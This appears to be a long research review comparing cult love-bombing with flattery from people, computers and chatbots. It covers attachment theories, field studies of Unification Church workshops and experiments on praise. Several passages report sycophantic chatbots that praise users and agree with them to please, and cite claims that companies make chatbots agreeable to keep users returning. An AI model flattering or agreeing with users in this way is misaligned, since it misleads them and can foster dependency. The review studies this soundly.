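Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver, who study close relationships, developed a model in which intimacy can form without harm or fear. A person reveals something about themselves, a listener responds, and the person judges the response. According to *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023), the person judges whether the listener understood them, validated their position and cared about their well-being. The belief that the listener did all three is called perceived responsiveness. In the model, this belief produces closeness, which makes further disclosure easier.

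*Mind the Gap*, a paper on attachment security, explains that responsive care is thought to make people's expectations of others secure, and inconsistent care to make them insecure. An intermittently kind partner might therefore produce an anxious bond, while the bond with a constantly kind partner might be calmer but just as real.

Much of the evidence comes from diaries. In *Intimacy as an interpersonal process* (1998), participants spent one or two weeks recording what they and the other person disclosed in each social interaction, how responsive the other person seemed and how intimate the exchange felt. Reis (2007) cites this work to support the view that disclosure alone does not create intimacy. He also describes a two-week diary study in which feeling understood and appreciated was by far the best predictor of how connected people felt on a given day.

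Reis and his colleagues asked both members of couples to record acts of support each day. Relationships improved from one day to the next when one partner gave support and the other noticed it, and also when someone perceived support that their partner had not reported giving. As Reis puts it, "feeling supported is more important than being supported." On this view, a recruiter's insincerity or a chatbot's lack of feeling need not prevent closeness if the recipient feels cared for.

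But these couples were married or living together, so an imagined act of support from a partner fits into a history of real ones. A chatbot user may know that no one is there to care about them, and so discount the kind words. The diaries are also observational. Reis thinks that responsiveness probably strengthens relationships and that good relationships probably also make partners seem more responsive.

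The theory distinguishes praise from understanding. According to Reis, a partner's admiration matters most when it concerns something central to the self, such as how one raises one's children, and much less when it concerns a taste for sushi. He adds that care that ignores the recipient's needs can seem unresponsive. The theory therefore predicts that constant praise for ordinary questions will stop working fairly soon, and some of the Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues did find it irritating. A chatbot that responds to what a user has just confided should do better. The same distinction applies to groups. When a dozen people applauded the dance that Geri-Ann Galanti had made up, they showed enthusiasm but little knowledge of her.

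People probably differ in how they respond to such attention. Reis reports that insecure people often overlook or dismiss a partner's warmth, which suggests that they would be harder to win over. Dohnány and colleagues expect anxious people to be easier to win over when the warmth comes from a chatbot, because they run no risk of rejection. Both could be right if people distrust warmth because they fear rejection, since the strangers who love-bomb a guest might still change their minds.

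Of these theories, perceived responsiveness applies most directly to a first meeting and needs the least adjustment to account for constant praise. Its main limitation is that it explains closeness but not attachment.

### The wish for total acceptance

Some therapists have explained love-bombing as an appeal to a child's wish for total acceptance. They argue that only a newborn is loved without conditions, so when smiling strangers seem to accept a recruit, faults included, the recruit begins to respond to them as good parents. In one description, members feed recruits pieces of orange by hand. Psychoanalysts call the recruit's response transference, the redirecting of feelings about a parent towards someone else. The recruit wants to please the new parent figures and goes along with small requests, such as skipping lunch to finish a lecture, and later with larger ones.

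This explanation was developed to explain recruitment. It accounts for the speed of the early bond better than theories of abuse do, and it also gives a reason for obedience. If it is correct, a chatbot should have an advantage over a group, because the chatbot's acceptance can continue indefinitely, while a group soon starts to reward good behaviour and discourage bad.

This explanation is difficult to test, however, because the childlike feelings are an interpretation of what recruits do, and an adult may enjoy a warm welcome without taking anyone for a parent. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026) offer a plainer explanation in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* They attribute joining to circumstances such as a personal crisis or a lack of social support, combined with a rewarding first offer of warmth, idealism and shared purpose. This explains the same early attraction,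 and researchers can check it by asking recruits about their lives before they joined. A chatbot can supply the warmth, but usually not the shared purpose.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction separates liking from wanting, while all the theories so far treat enjoying someone's company and seeking it as much the same thing. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, define liking as the pleasure a reward gives and wanting as the pull towards it, which a reminder of the reward can trigger. The two depend on partly different brain systems. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in two reward-related brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when a sweet solution reached their mouths.

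According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more reactive in susceptible people and leaves pleasure unchanged or reduced. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol problems wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The increased wanting can last for years after someone stops using the drug.

Under the theory, a user could enjoy compliments less each week and still feel a growing urge to open the app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in randomised trials of relationship-seeking AI. Over four weeks, the AI's appeal fell while users' separation distress rose. Uncertainty can also increase wanting, according to the theory. Rats are more strongly drawn to a signal that leads to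 food half the time than to one that always does, so constant praise should create less wanting than unpredictable praise, though not necessarily none. Chatbot praise may also be less predictable than it looks, because a user can count on a compliment and still not know whether the next reply will be moving or dull.

Robinson and Berridge designed the theory for drugs, which act on the brain directly, and later extended it to gambling, binge eating and similar behaviour, based mostly on evidence from brain scans. They also stress that most people who try drugs never become addicted. The comparison between addiction and cult membership is even looser, and Tinelli and colleagues describe it as conceptual. A rise in wanting among some chatbot users would resemble the early stages of addiction, but it would not prove that the same brain changes had occurred.

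### Predictions for constant praise

To compare these theories fairly, researchers need to observe a bond after the novelty has passed. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026), which adapts criteria from the attachment researcher Mary Ainsworth, sets a minimum of a few weeks. It also requires that the person be distressed when contact is actually interrupted, so asking people to imagine losing a chatbot would not count.

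Strong distress after weeks of constant praise would count against the view that attachment requires harm or fear, but several other theories could explain it. How long people keep trying to return would help distinguish those theories. Intermittent reinforcement predicts that they give up fairly soon, while the theory of liking and wanting predicts that reminders will draw some of them back for months. Obedience would most clearly show a difference between groups and chatbots, because only the wish for total acceptance gives a reason to expect unconditional praise to produce much obedience.

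The table gives the predictions for a group or chatbot that praises someone constantly and never causes fear or harm. Most are inferred from the theories, and "unclear" means that a theory gives little guidance.

| Theory | Speed of onset | Change over weeks | Distress at separation | Persistence after loss | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reinforcement | Fast | Steady while the praise lasts | Sharp but brief | Short | Low, unless praise depends on complying |
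| Traumatic bonding | Slow, if a bond forms at all | Little growth | Low | Short | Low |
| Fear and refuge (Stein) | No fear-driven bond | None | Low, unless the person has no other source of comfort | Short | Low |
| Perceived responsiveness | Fast, once the person feels understood | Grows if replies fit the person; fades if praise is generic | Moderate | Unclear | More disclosure; obedience unclear |
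| Wish for total acceptance | Very fast | Steady while acceptance seems total | High | Unclear | High |
| Liking and wanting | Liking at once, wanting later | Liking holds or falls; wanting grows in some people | Craving, mainly in susceptible people | Long in susceptible people | More contact; obedience unclear |

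## Field studies of recruitment workshops

A researcher at a recruitment workshop can count the guests who go home as well as those who join. Much of the research on these workshops concerns the Unification Church, which gave newcomers two or more days of nearly constant attention. This research is the best available evidence on how often people join after being love-bombed. It doesn't directly measure attachment, though, since a guest can join for the teaching, or grow fond of the members and still go home.

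### Lofland's stages

The sociologist John Lofland studied the church twice. When he first encountered it, it was an obscure sect struggling to survive on the American West Coast. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) used the life histories of early members to identify seven conditions for conversion. A future convert feels lasting tension, looks to religion for solutions and sees himself as a religious seeker. He meets the group at a turning point in his life, has or forms a bond of affection with at least one member, and has few ties outside it. To become an active worker for the group, he also needs intensive contact with its members.

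Affection was thus one of several conditions for joining, and its influence depended partly on how much affection people could find elsewhere. In *Networks and Religion*, a review of research on social ties in religious life, Everton notes that the people who joined tended to have more ties to members than to non-members.

About a decade later, Lofland found the same church recruiting in a much more organised way. His 1977 account has five stages: picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing. Members approached strangers in public places and invited them to dinner, then to a weekend in the country that filled their time and kept them away from outsiders. In the fourth stage, loving, members lavished affection on guests in that setting. Committing was the gradual move into full-time membership.

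In this sequence, members were most affectionate when they already had their guests largely to themselves. A guest who stayed until Sunday may have enjoyed the warmth, but may also have had no time to think about leaving. Lofland observed these conditions together, so his account can't separate their effects. Chatbots can also be affectionate, but their users are free to close the app and phone a friend. If isolation accounted for much of the weekends' success, love-bombing there is weak evidence of what a chatbot's praise can do alone.

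Scharff's *Autobiography of a Former Moonie* divides recruitment into "luring and locking". Luring begins with a first contact and a series of small, growing commitments. The guest then attends a workshop, under isolation and pressure, and agrees to stay on. Scharff does not list affection as a separate step, although it could help at any stage.

Lofland thought the church might have built one of the most effective conversion organisations ever devised. He also came to believe that recruits took an active part in their own conversion. According to *Conversion* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, he encouraged researchers to "scrutinize how people go about converting themselves". Guests also judged their hosts, and many decided not to join.

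### Barker's study in Britain

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, set out to learn how well-educated, middle-class young people came to join the church. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that her interest began when the church invited her to a conference in London, where its young hosts "smiled just a bit too much". A member later complained to her that another sociologist was about to present a paper on the church based only on the media and one disaffected former member. Barker replied that the church hadn't given scholars much choice, and the member asked whether she would study it if she had access.

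It took her about two years to get the conditions she wanted. A public research council paid for the work. The church gave her a complete list of its British members, so she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and to control groups outside the church, and lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time.

Barker then traced what became of more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. The table gives her results per 1,000 guests. The last column gives the number of people in each row as a share of the row above.

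| Point reached | Guests | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | |
| Had any further involvement | about 100 | 10% |
| Joined for more than a week | about 80 | about 80% |
| Were members two years later | under 40 | under half |

The church lost by far the most guests right after the workshop, when they had just received its most concentrated affection. Most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years. No memoir could have revealed this pattern, because finding it required counting the 900 people who had nothing more to do with the church.

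Barker's hosts also love-bombed her. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of her book in The Spectator, repeats two of her examples. Someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". *The making of a Moonie* (Barker, 1989; first published 1984) discusses love-bombing in the same chapter as deception and control of the guest's environment. Guests met all three together. Members never left them alone and withheld important information about the church. Among American members, 18% admitted joining without realising it was Moon's church. The New York Review of Books reports that recruits learned a doctrine of "heavenly deception", under which they did not owe outsiders the truth.

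Barker concluded that none of this was irresistible. Joiners and non-joiners had attended the same kind of workshop, so the workshop alone could not explain why their decisions differed. She therefore looked at what the guests had been like beforehand. When she asked what their ideals had been when they met the church, the answer that best distinguished members from the rest was that they had an ideal of "something" but did not know what it was. Members also tended to have had a dip in happiness and self-confidence at a later age than usual. She placed the explanation "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole" than the brainwashing one.

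She also found that members had not generally come from unhappy families, and that a happy childhood could even make someone more likely to join. This counts against the simplest version of the therapists' theory that recruits are looking for the parental love they missed. But a person who grew up in a warm household might feel at home sooner in a group that behaves like a warm family.

Barker's argument is strong against the claim that nobody can resist the technique, but weaker against the claim that it works on a few susceptible people. Guests at the same workshop may not have received equal affection, since members had reason to concentrate on the more promising ones. Even the same compliment could mean much more to a guest who had just lost a job or a girlfriend.

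### The dispute over the joining rate

Defenders of the mind-control theory thought Barker's figures supported them. They replied that keeping almost 4% of guests after a single overnight programme was remarkable. They estimated that only about 1% of the people who attended Billy Graham's evangelical rallies answered his call to come forward, and those people then returned to their families and jobs, while the Unification Church's recruits became full-time missionaries. The defenders added that no responsible supporter of the theory had claimed mind control worked on everyone, just as doctors don't expect a painkiller to cure every headache.

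They were right that a method can be powerful and still fail with most people, but the comparison with Graham is loose. Many people at a Christian rally are already Christians and have no need to come forward, while Barker's guests had agreed to spend a weekend with a group they barely knew. A church that attracts curious young people with few commitments could do better than Graham even if its members were rather cold.

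The same defenders also argued that mind control is defined by its conditions, regardless of its results. If so, the 90% who left are not evidence against the theory, but neither the 4% who stayed nor even a high joining rate could be evidence for it.

Neither side had a suitable comparison group. Barker's control groups answered questionnaires but did not attend a workshop. To measure the effect of the affection, she needed a second set of similar guests who heard the same lectures in the same place from members who were merely polite. Without that group, her figures are compatible with either a small or a large effect. If 3.5% of those guests had become lasting members, love-bombing would have added very little to the church's 4%. If only 0.5% had, it would have increased recruitment about eightfold.

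Such an experiment would also have had to be large. Suppose the church had randomly assigned 1,000 guests to each kind of workshop, and 40 from the affectionate one had joined, against 20 from the polite one. Chance can produce a gap of about 15, so a true halving of the joining rate would have been only just detectable. With 100 guests in each group, the difference would have been four people against two, which could easily have been due to chance.

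The London rate may not apply elsewhere either. The psychologist Langone (2005) describes the church's programme at Boonville, California, as systematic and relatively effective. Some English members regarded the Americans as "fanatics", and Langone suggests that Boonville may have been extreme even within the church. Christopher Edwards, whose memoir gives one of the fullest descriptions of love-bombing, was recruited there, so some of the most vivid testimony comes from a different setting than Barker's joining rate.

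Langone also explains how the Unification Church came to dominate ideas about cults. In a 1986 survey of 426 former members of various groups, 44% had belonged to the Unification Church and about 70% had been through a deprogramming. Langone later surveyed about 300 people from 101 groups. Only 5% came from the Unification Church, and 60% had left without any intervention. Many of these groups did not resemble Boonville at all, so even an exact measure of love-bombing's effect there would not establish how cults in general recruit.

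### Friendship and staying

Other researchers looked more directly at guests' and members' ties to the group. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter first studied people who had already joined. For *The "Moonies"* (1979), he and his colleagues gave 237 church members a 216-item questionnaire. The members scored below average on well-being for their age and sex, but remembered being considerably more distressed before their conversion. This fits the idea that a warm group relieves unhappy people, which gives them a reason to stay.

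The evidence for that relief is weak because members described their old lives while still in the church, where a story of rescue would have been welcome. A critic of Galanter's research also doubted that members of a closely supervised group could answer freely. In a later study of former members, answers were supposedly anonymous, but Galanter had his project team identify which respondents had been deprogrammed.

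A study Galanter published in the American Journal of Psychiatry in 1980 had a stronger design. He measured workshop guests' ties to the group as some left and others stayed, so his data included the people who went home. Such measurements can link closeness with staying, but they can't establish whether the closeness or the wish to stay came first, since a guest already won over by the lectures may try harder to befriend the lecturers.

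Rodney Stark, Lofland's former co-author, and William Bainbridge examined personal ties in two very different groups in 1980. Among Mormons, they found that people were much more likely to convert if they had first made friends with members. Ordinary members, rather than door-to-door missionaries, were the church's main recruiters, through their friendships with people outside the church. A blog post that shares its title with Everton's review, *Networks and Religion* (2014), describes Mormon guidance that members should form the friendship first and play down or avoid religion while doing so. The friendships were therefore partly strategic, but they could develop over a long period and between people who were already neighbors or coworkers.

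The second group expected the world to end soon. According to Everton, 14% of the leaders' close relatives left it, compared with 25% of those connected to the leaders only through other relatives, such as in-laws. Among people with no family in the group, two-thirds left. This suggests that ties to members do keep people in. But these were mostly family ties that had existed long before the group, and relatives also share homes, money and opinions. A love-bombed stranger is more like the people with no relatives in the group, most of whom left.

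Friendship appears so often in studies of conversion that some researchers have considered it essential. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies, covering groups from Hare Krishna to a UFO cult, against the seven conditions that Lofland and Stark had proposed. Only bonds of affection with members and intensive contact with them seemed indispensable. In an earlier paper, *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips studied converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and found that only intensive contact seemed essential.

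Greil and Rudy acknowledge that the ten studies defined and measured the conditions differently, and that they often had to trust the original researcher's judgement. A more basic limit is that research on converts can suggest that everyone who joined had friends in the group, but it doesn't show how many people made friends there and left anyway. A bond could be necessary for joining and still be a poor predictor of it, if most people who form one don't join.

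Geri-Ann Galanti's weekend at the church's Californian camp illustrates how a quick bond can influence a visitor. As far as Galanti could tell, the lectures left her beliefs untouched, and some of the hosts' methods were too obvious to work on her. Her "spiritual father", the member assigned to her, kept insisting that they were alike and said she reminded him of a close friend. Someone else compared her to a sister-in-law. Yet by the end she had stopped thinking about things she knew perfectly well, including the church's dangerous late-night fundraising and its members' poverty, because "the people seemed good, so by association, the group did too."

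The next step would have been a seven-day seminar. Galanti points out that a guest could agree to it while still doubting the doctrine, just to spend more time with people she liked. Another outsider, who strongly opposed the church's politics, spent a week at its seminary in Barrytown, New York. After two days he was anxious and seriously doubting beliefs he had held since he was thirteen. He was wary and knew the doctrine well before he arrived, and this did not protect him. But affection seems an unlikely cause of his doubts, because he experienced the effect as extreme anxiety.

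The field studies suggest that affection helps keep people at the workshops, where they hear more lectures and get to know more members, though most still leave. Two visitors' experiences can't establish how much it helps, but they suggest why the first few days matter. Visitors can come to like the members before they believe the teachings, which can give them a reason to stay long enough for belief to develop.

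Watching a workshop is also an unreliable way to tell who has become attached. Greil and Rudy cite the sociologist Robert Balch, who warned after studying a UFO cult that people may act like converts in public without being fully converted. In his view, joining begins with learning a role, and firm belief usually comes much later. A guest who sings and hugs everyone on Saturday night may be attached to the group or may only be playing the role expected of a guest.

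### Affection that depends on agreement

The hosts' warmth was partly conditional. In 1977 the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo and two colleagues described how recruiters freely gave smiles, praise, physical contact and apparent love, but when a recruit did or said something unacceptable, every member present would immediately look sad rather than angry. Because recruits were guests, they felt guilty for upsetting their hosts, and this made them more likely to agree next time.

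This is a mild form of contingent affection. The members don't reject the dissenting guest or stop caring, and their sadness might even seem like a sign of how much they care. But the guest can restore the smiles by agreeing, so the arrangement rewards agreement and not just attendance. A sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, tends to give way and stay cheerful when its user objects, which teaches the user that objecting is safe.

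Christopher Edwards, in later writing on how the church converted people, described a subtler adjustment at first contact. Recruiters encouraged a stranger to reveal personal details and offered some of their own in return, which might be invented. For example, a recruiter could claim to love country music after meeting somebody who did. Here the recruiter adapts to the guest, as a chatbot does to its user, and the pressure on the guest to adapt comes later. This exchange of personal details also resembles the one in Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy.

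Galanter saw that a workshop could discourage dissent without any display of sadness. Members steered conversation back to the chosen themes, and small groups included enough members to keep the leaders in control. Members could often head off a contrary opinion before a guest expressed it. Galanti kept quiet about her favourite part of the day, the volleyball, for a similar reason, although nobody had shown disappointment in her.

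These descriptions by skilled observers agree fairly well, but none measures how strongly members' affection depended on guests' agreement. An observer could measure this by recording each guest's remarks and how warmly members responded in the next minute, then comparing responses to agreement with responses to doubt. Without such a record, the observers may have remembered the few moments when a room went quiet and forgotten the many objections that members met with a smile.

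Field studies offer even less evidence that affection fades after someone joins. To show that it does, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first dinner through their first year and record how members treated them at each point. Barker tracked membership and found that most joiners soon left, but departure rates don't show whether the group had become colder. A member might leave an affectionate group because the work is exhausting or because they doubt that its leader is the Messiah.

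Barker heard four former members of new religions speak at a meeting of FAIR, a British organisation for worried relatives of cult members. They said the ideology and the members' enthusiasm had attracted them, and that they had later become disillusioned or just wanted to move on. The audience pressed them to say how they had been brainwashed, and they resisted. When the chair asked whether the four had any advice for relatives, a woman stood up and shouted, "We don't want to hear this."

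Accounts of harsher treatment come disproportionately from former members who were deprogrammed. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that studies repeatedly found them more condemning than those who had left by themselves. She adds that most people's accounts of joining and leaving grow more selective over time. The harsher accounts may still be accurate, because people who were treated badly may also have had families more determined to get them out. But the share of former members who describe a withdrawal of affection depends heavily on whom a researcher asks.

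Some decline in attention after joining seems likely, because a church that surrounds each guest with a dozen admirers needs its existing members to do the admiring. Within weeks, a recruit such as Edwards had gone from receiving this attention to giving it. He might still have been well liked, but fewer people would have been spending their weekends telling him so. Unlike punishment for disobedience, or the shunning that some groups impose on people who leave, this loss would happen even to a member who did everything right.

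## Laboratory experiments on flattery by people and computers

Experimenters can isolate the effect of praise by praising some people and not others and comparing the two groups. Observers at a recruitment workshop cannot separate that effect from everything else that happens there. Social psychologists have used experiments to test whether flattery fails when the flatterer wants something, and whether people prefer praise they had to win. Recruiters and chatbots appear to differ on both points.

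### Flatterers with something to gain

The American psychologist Edward Jones gave the classic account of flattery in his book *Ingratiation* (1964). Ingratiation means trying to make a particular person like you, usually for some benefit. The tactics Jones described include complimenting the person and agreeing with their opinions, and chatbots do both. He also described a dilemma for flatterers, which is that depending more on someone's goodwill gives them more reason to flatter, but also gives the other person more reason to distrust the flattery. For example, a customer has more reason to doubt a compliment on their taste from a salesman on commission than from another shopper.

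A recruiting group can avoid the dilemma by hiding what it stands to gain. Christopher Edwards's hosts at Boonville did not tell him that their farm belonged to the Unification Church, so he had less reason to wonder why they found him so interesting. But Geri-Ann Galanti knew what her hosts wanted and still enjoyed their compliments.

Research supports the idea that suspicion gives only partial protection. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier studies and found that ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the flatterer's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the flatterer. The effects varied with the tactic and with how transparent the attempt seemed, which fits Jones's account. They may also be smaller outside the laboratory. In a 2003 meta-analysis of influence tactics at work,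 Higgins and colleagues found that ingratiation correlated with ratings at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies.

Suspicion also depends on who receives the compliment. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), the psychologist Roos Vonk compared people who were flattered with people who watched. The observers tended to suspect the flatterer's motives, while the targets judged the flatterer more favourably. Vonk attributes the difference to people's wish to believe good things about themselves, which doesn't apply when the compliment is paid to someone else.

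The people who rated chatbots for Rehani and colleagues were observers too. *Observing flattery*, a paper by Chan and Sengupta, gives another reason why observers may react badly. Even when a compliment to somebody else seems sincere, observers compare themselves with the person praised, which can sour their immediate reaction. In *CompanionSim* (2026), raters found chatbots that had been prompted to act like companions slightly less likable and trustworthy than other chatbots, though someone receiving the companionship might have disagreed.

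Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery with an obvious motive in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). According to their university, HKUST in Hong Kong, 55 students in one of the studies read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. A store that praises strangers is trying to sell to them and has no way of knowing whether the praise is true. The researchers measured the students' immediate reactions to the store and their considered opinions of it. Three days later, they asked the students again about the store and about their intentions to buy from it.

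When the students had time to think, they discounted the praise and judged the store less favourably than in their immediate reactions. But HKUST (2010) quotes the researchers as saying that "despite the correction, a positive impact of flattery may still be observed." The immediate reaction also influenced what followed more than the corrected opinion did, according to the abstract published by the American Marketing Association. A guest who dismisses a compliment at dinner might therefore still feel friendlier towards the hosts a few days later.

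Medical Economics reports that the effect was stronger in students who criticised themselves and weaker in those who practised self-affirmation. This could help explain why many people who describe becoming attached to a group or a chatbot had been lonely or unsure of themselves. However, a more favourable view of a shop after three days is much weaker than attachment, and a shop that sends one leaflet asks far less of people than a group that wants its guests to move in.

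### Fogg and Nass's flattering computer

A computer is a useful flatterer for an experiment because it has nothing to gain. Clifford Nass, who studied communication at Stanford, argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. The Chronicle of Higher Education (2010) describes one of his experiments, in which people rated software more highly when they rated it on the same computer that had run it, as if to spare the computer's feelings. They all insisted that they would never bother to be polite to a computer.

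Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, applied this idea to flattery. They had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task and divided them into three groups:

- The "sincere praise" group believed that the computer's compliments reflected the quality of their work.
- The "flattery" group also received compliments, but knew that these had no connection with what they did.
- The "generic feedback" group received comments without praise.

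Compared with the generic-feedback group, the people who knew their praise was meaningless were in a better mood, rated their own performance higher, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. People who believed the praise was sincere responded in much the same way. Nass and Yen add in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that participants considered the flattering computer just as smart as the supposedly accurate one, although the experimenters had told them the flattering one could not evaluate their work.

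The experiment gives stronger evidence that praise has an effect than that sincere and meaningless praise work equally well. Its 41 participants were split into three groups of about 14, and two groups of that size must differ by about 0.8 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate advantage for sincere praise. It does show that people can enjoy praise from a source they know has no motive and no opinion of them.

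No group worked with a computer that stood to gain from flattering them, so the experiment does not show that the lack of a motive made the praise more effective. An experimenter could test this by telling half the participants that the computer's maker earned money whenever they played another round. If Jones was right, the flattery should have less effect on those participants.

Chatbot users are in a similar position to those hypothetical participants, because a company may profit when they return. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, contrast human flattery, which serves the flatterer's goals, with chatbot flattery, which emerges from training and design. Mishra (2024), in *AI's Honey Trap*, argues that companies deliberately make chatbots agreeable, knowing that people like to be agreed with. A user who accepts this argument has reason to suspect the company's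 motives, even if the chatbot has none. But suspicion may not protect that user. According to Fortune (2026), Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of a recent trial of flattering chatbots, told reporters that such chatbots affect even users who recognise the sycophancy.

### Later experiments with computers

Researchers who followed Fogg and Nass found the effect less general than it had seemed. Lee (2008), in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, had people play a trivia game with a computer they knew might give wrong answers. Flattery improved their impressions of the computer only among women, and only when the words appeared with a cartoon character instead of in a synthetic voice. It also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. Flattery can therefore make people like a computer more without making them more compliant,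 which is a problem for any theory in which flattery leads directly to compliance.

In *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, Johnson and Gardner (2005) summarise their earlier experiment, in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's. Most computer users the researchers asked expected the opposite. The experienced participants felt better after the flattery, tended to believe it and rated the computer's performance more highly.

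The effect appeared among women in one experiment and experienced users in another, which isn't a clear pattern. By chance, a weak effect can be statistically significant in one part of a small sample and not in another. These results are good evidence that flattery from a computer can work, but they don't reliably show who is most susceptible to it.

Two other experiments reached different conclusions about how people interpret a computer's praise. When a person praises someone for completing an easy task, the compliment can backfire because it implies that the speaker expected very little. Criticism for failing a hard task can imply the opposite. *Affective feedback from computers* (Mishra, 2006) used a computer to repeat an experiment that had shown this pattern with human evaluators. The participants took the computer's feedback at "face value" and preferred praise even for easy tasks.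 They seemed unwilling to think about a computer's intentions as deeply as a person's.

This would give chatbots an advantage over recruiters, because a workshop guest may wonder why a dozen people are applauding an ordinary dance, while a chatbot user may simply enjoy the praise. But in *Criticism or Praise?*, a study of 134 participants, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) found that those who read criticism from a computer reported higher motivation and a higher opinion of their own ability than those who received praise. They also thought the computer more intelligent. Participants in that experiment seem to have read something into what the computer said.

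People also put less effort into a relationship with a computer. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a text conversation with a computer program, but told some of them that their partner was a person. Those who believed they were talking to a person did much more to establish a relationship. Praise from a machine may therefore please people but prompt them to give less in return than praise from a person would.

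Computers have changed a great deal since these experiments. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the idea that people respond socially to computers as still valid, but notes evidence that it may no longer hold for desktop PCs, where researchers first tested it. The effect may have faded as people got used to PCs, but chatbots differ from them in ways that could restore it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas a current chatbot can adapt to its user and remember earlier conversations.

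A chatbot that replies "That's a great point" offers the same kind of praise as Fogg and Nass's computer. A companion app can instead bring up a stressful meeting that the user mentioned last week and praise their resilience. Du and colleagues hypothesize that such personal flattery will produce more emotional dependency, but they did not test this.

### Praise and agreement from a language model

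*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports the language-model experiment closest to *Silicon sycophants*. In it, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for just under six minutes on average. The chatbot either praised the participant or stayed neutral in tone, and either came to agree with the participant or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated it on seven-point scales. The experiment did not directly replicate Fogg and Nass's work, because nobody learned beforehand that the praise was meaningless.

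Praise made the chatbot seem more like a human presence, with an average rating of 4.10 against 3.56 for the neutral version. Participants who felt this presence more strongly also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. When the chatbot adopted their view, people were less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws.

Combining praise with agreement worked less well. Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity by whether it seemed artificial, insincere or pretending in order to please.

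| | Came round to the participant's view | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the participant | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Stayed neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that both praised people and agreed with them, which is how people usually imagine a sycophantic chatbot, seemed the least authentic of the four. Love-bombing is closer to the version that praised people but held its position. If the result carries over, recruiters may seem more sincere than a sycophantic chatbot because they don't agree with everything a guest says. But the chatbot that held its position was giving a balanced account of self-driving cars, and a guest may react quite differently to a lecturer who insists that Sun Myung Moon is the Messiah.

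The differences in authenticity are also small, and the test of praise was weak because participants barely noticed the difference between the praising and neutral chatbots. When Sun and Wang asked how complimentary, warm and friendly the chatbot had been, the praising version averaged 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. More lavish praise might have had a larger effect, either by making the chatbot seem friendlier or by making its insincerity obvious.

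### Constant praise and praise that has to be won

Most of the experiments so far compared praise with neutral comments or criticism. In 1965, Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder asked whether the order of praise and criticism also matters. The textbook chapter *Attraction and Rejection* (2010) describes their question as whether people are more attracted to someone who grows to like them than to someone who has liked them from the beginning.

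Aronson and Linder had 80 female students each hold seven short conversations with another student, who was secretly working for the experimenters. After each conversation, the participant overheard the other student giving an opinion of her. The opinions stayed favourable, stayed unfavourable, or changed from one to the other partway through. At the end, the participant rated how much she liked the other student on a scale from −10 to 10.

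| Early opinions | Later opinions | Mean liking |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 7.67 |
| Favourable | Favourable | 6.42 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 2.52 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 0.87 |

Participants liked the student who had praised them all along less than the one who had been won over, even though they had heard fewer compliments from the latter. Aronson and Linder thought the early criticism might have made people anxious, so that the later praise came as a relief. Someone who changes her mind may also seem more discerning than someone who approves of everything. Some ChatGPT users studied by Noshin and colleagues similarly complained that its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position.

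However, constant praise did nearly as well. Its score of 6.42 was high on a scale that stops at 10, and only 1.25 points below the score for praise that had to be won. The experiment therefore suggests that a chatbot that constantly praises its user would be liked slightly less than one whose praise had to be won, but it does not support the idea that constant praise fails.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with accounts of cults. A group that love-bombs newcomers and later criticises them follows the sequence that produced the least liking, though the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Star Spider's friends treated her this way, yet she stayed for years because she believed she needed them to become a better person. Laboratory participants do not need a stranger in this way. The sequence also differs from intermittent reinforcement, in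 which praise keeps returning unpredictably.

Later attempts to reproduce the experiment had mixed results. Tognoli and Keisner repeated it in 1972 and did not find the advantage for praise that had to be won. Clore, Wiggins and Itkin had more success in 1975, when they showed students a film of a woman behaving warmly or coldly towards a man. The students expected him to be most attracted to her when she began coldly and then warmed to him. But they were predicting somebody else's feelings, and may have been drawing on the plots of romantic films. The advantage is too unreliable to be strong evidence in a comparison of groups and chatbots.

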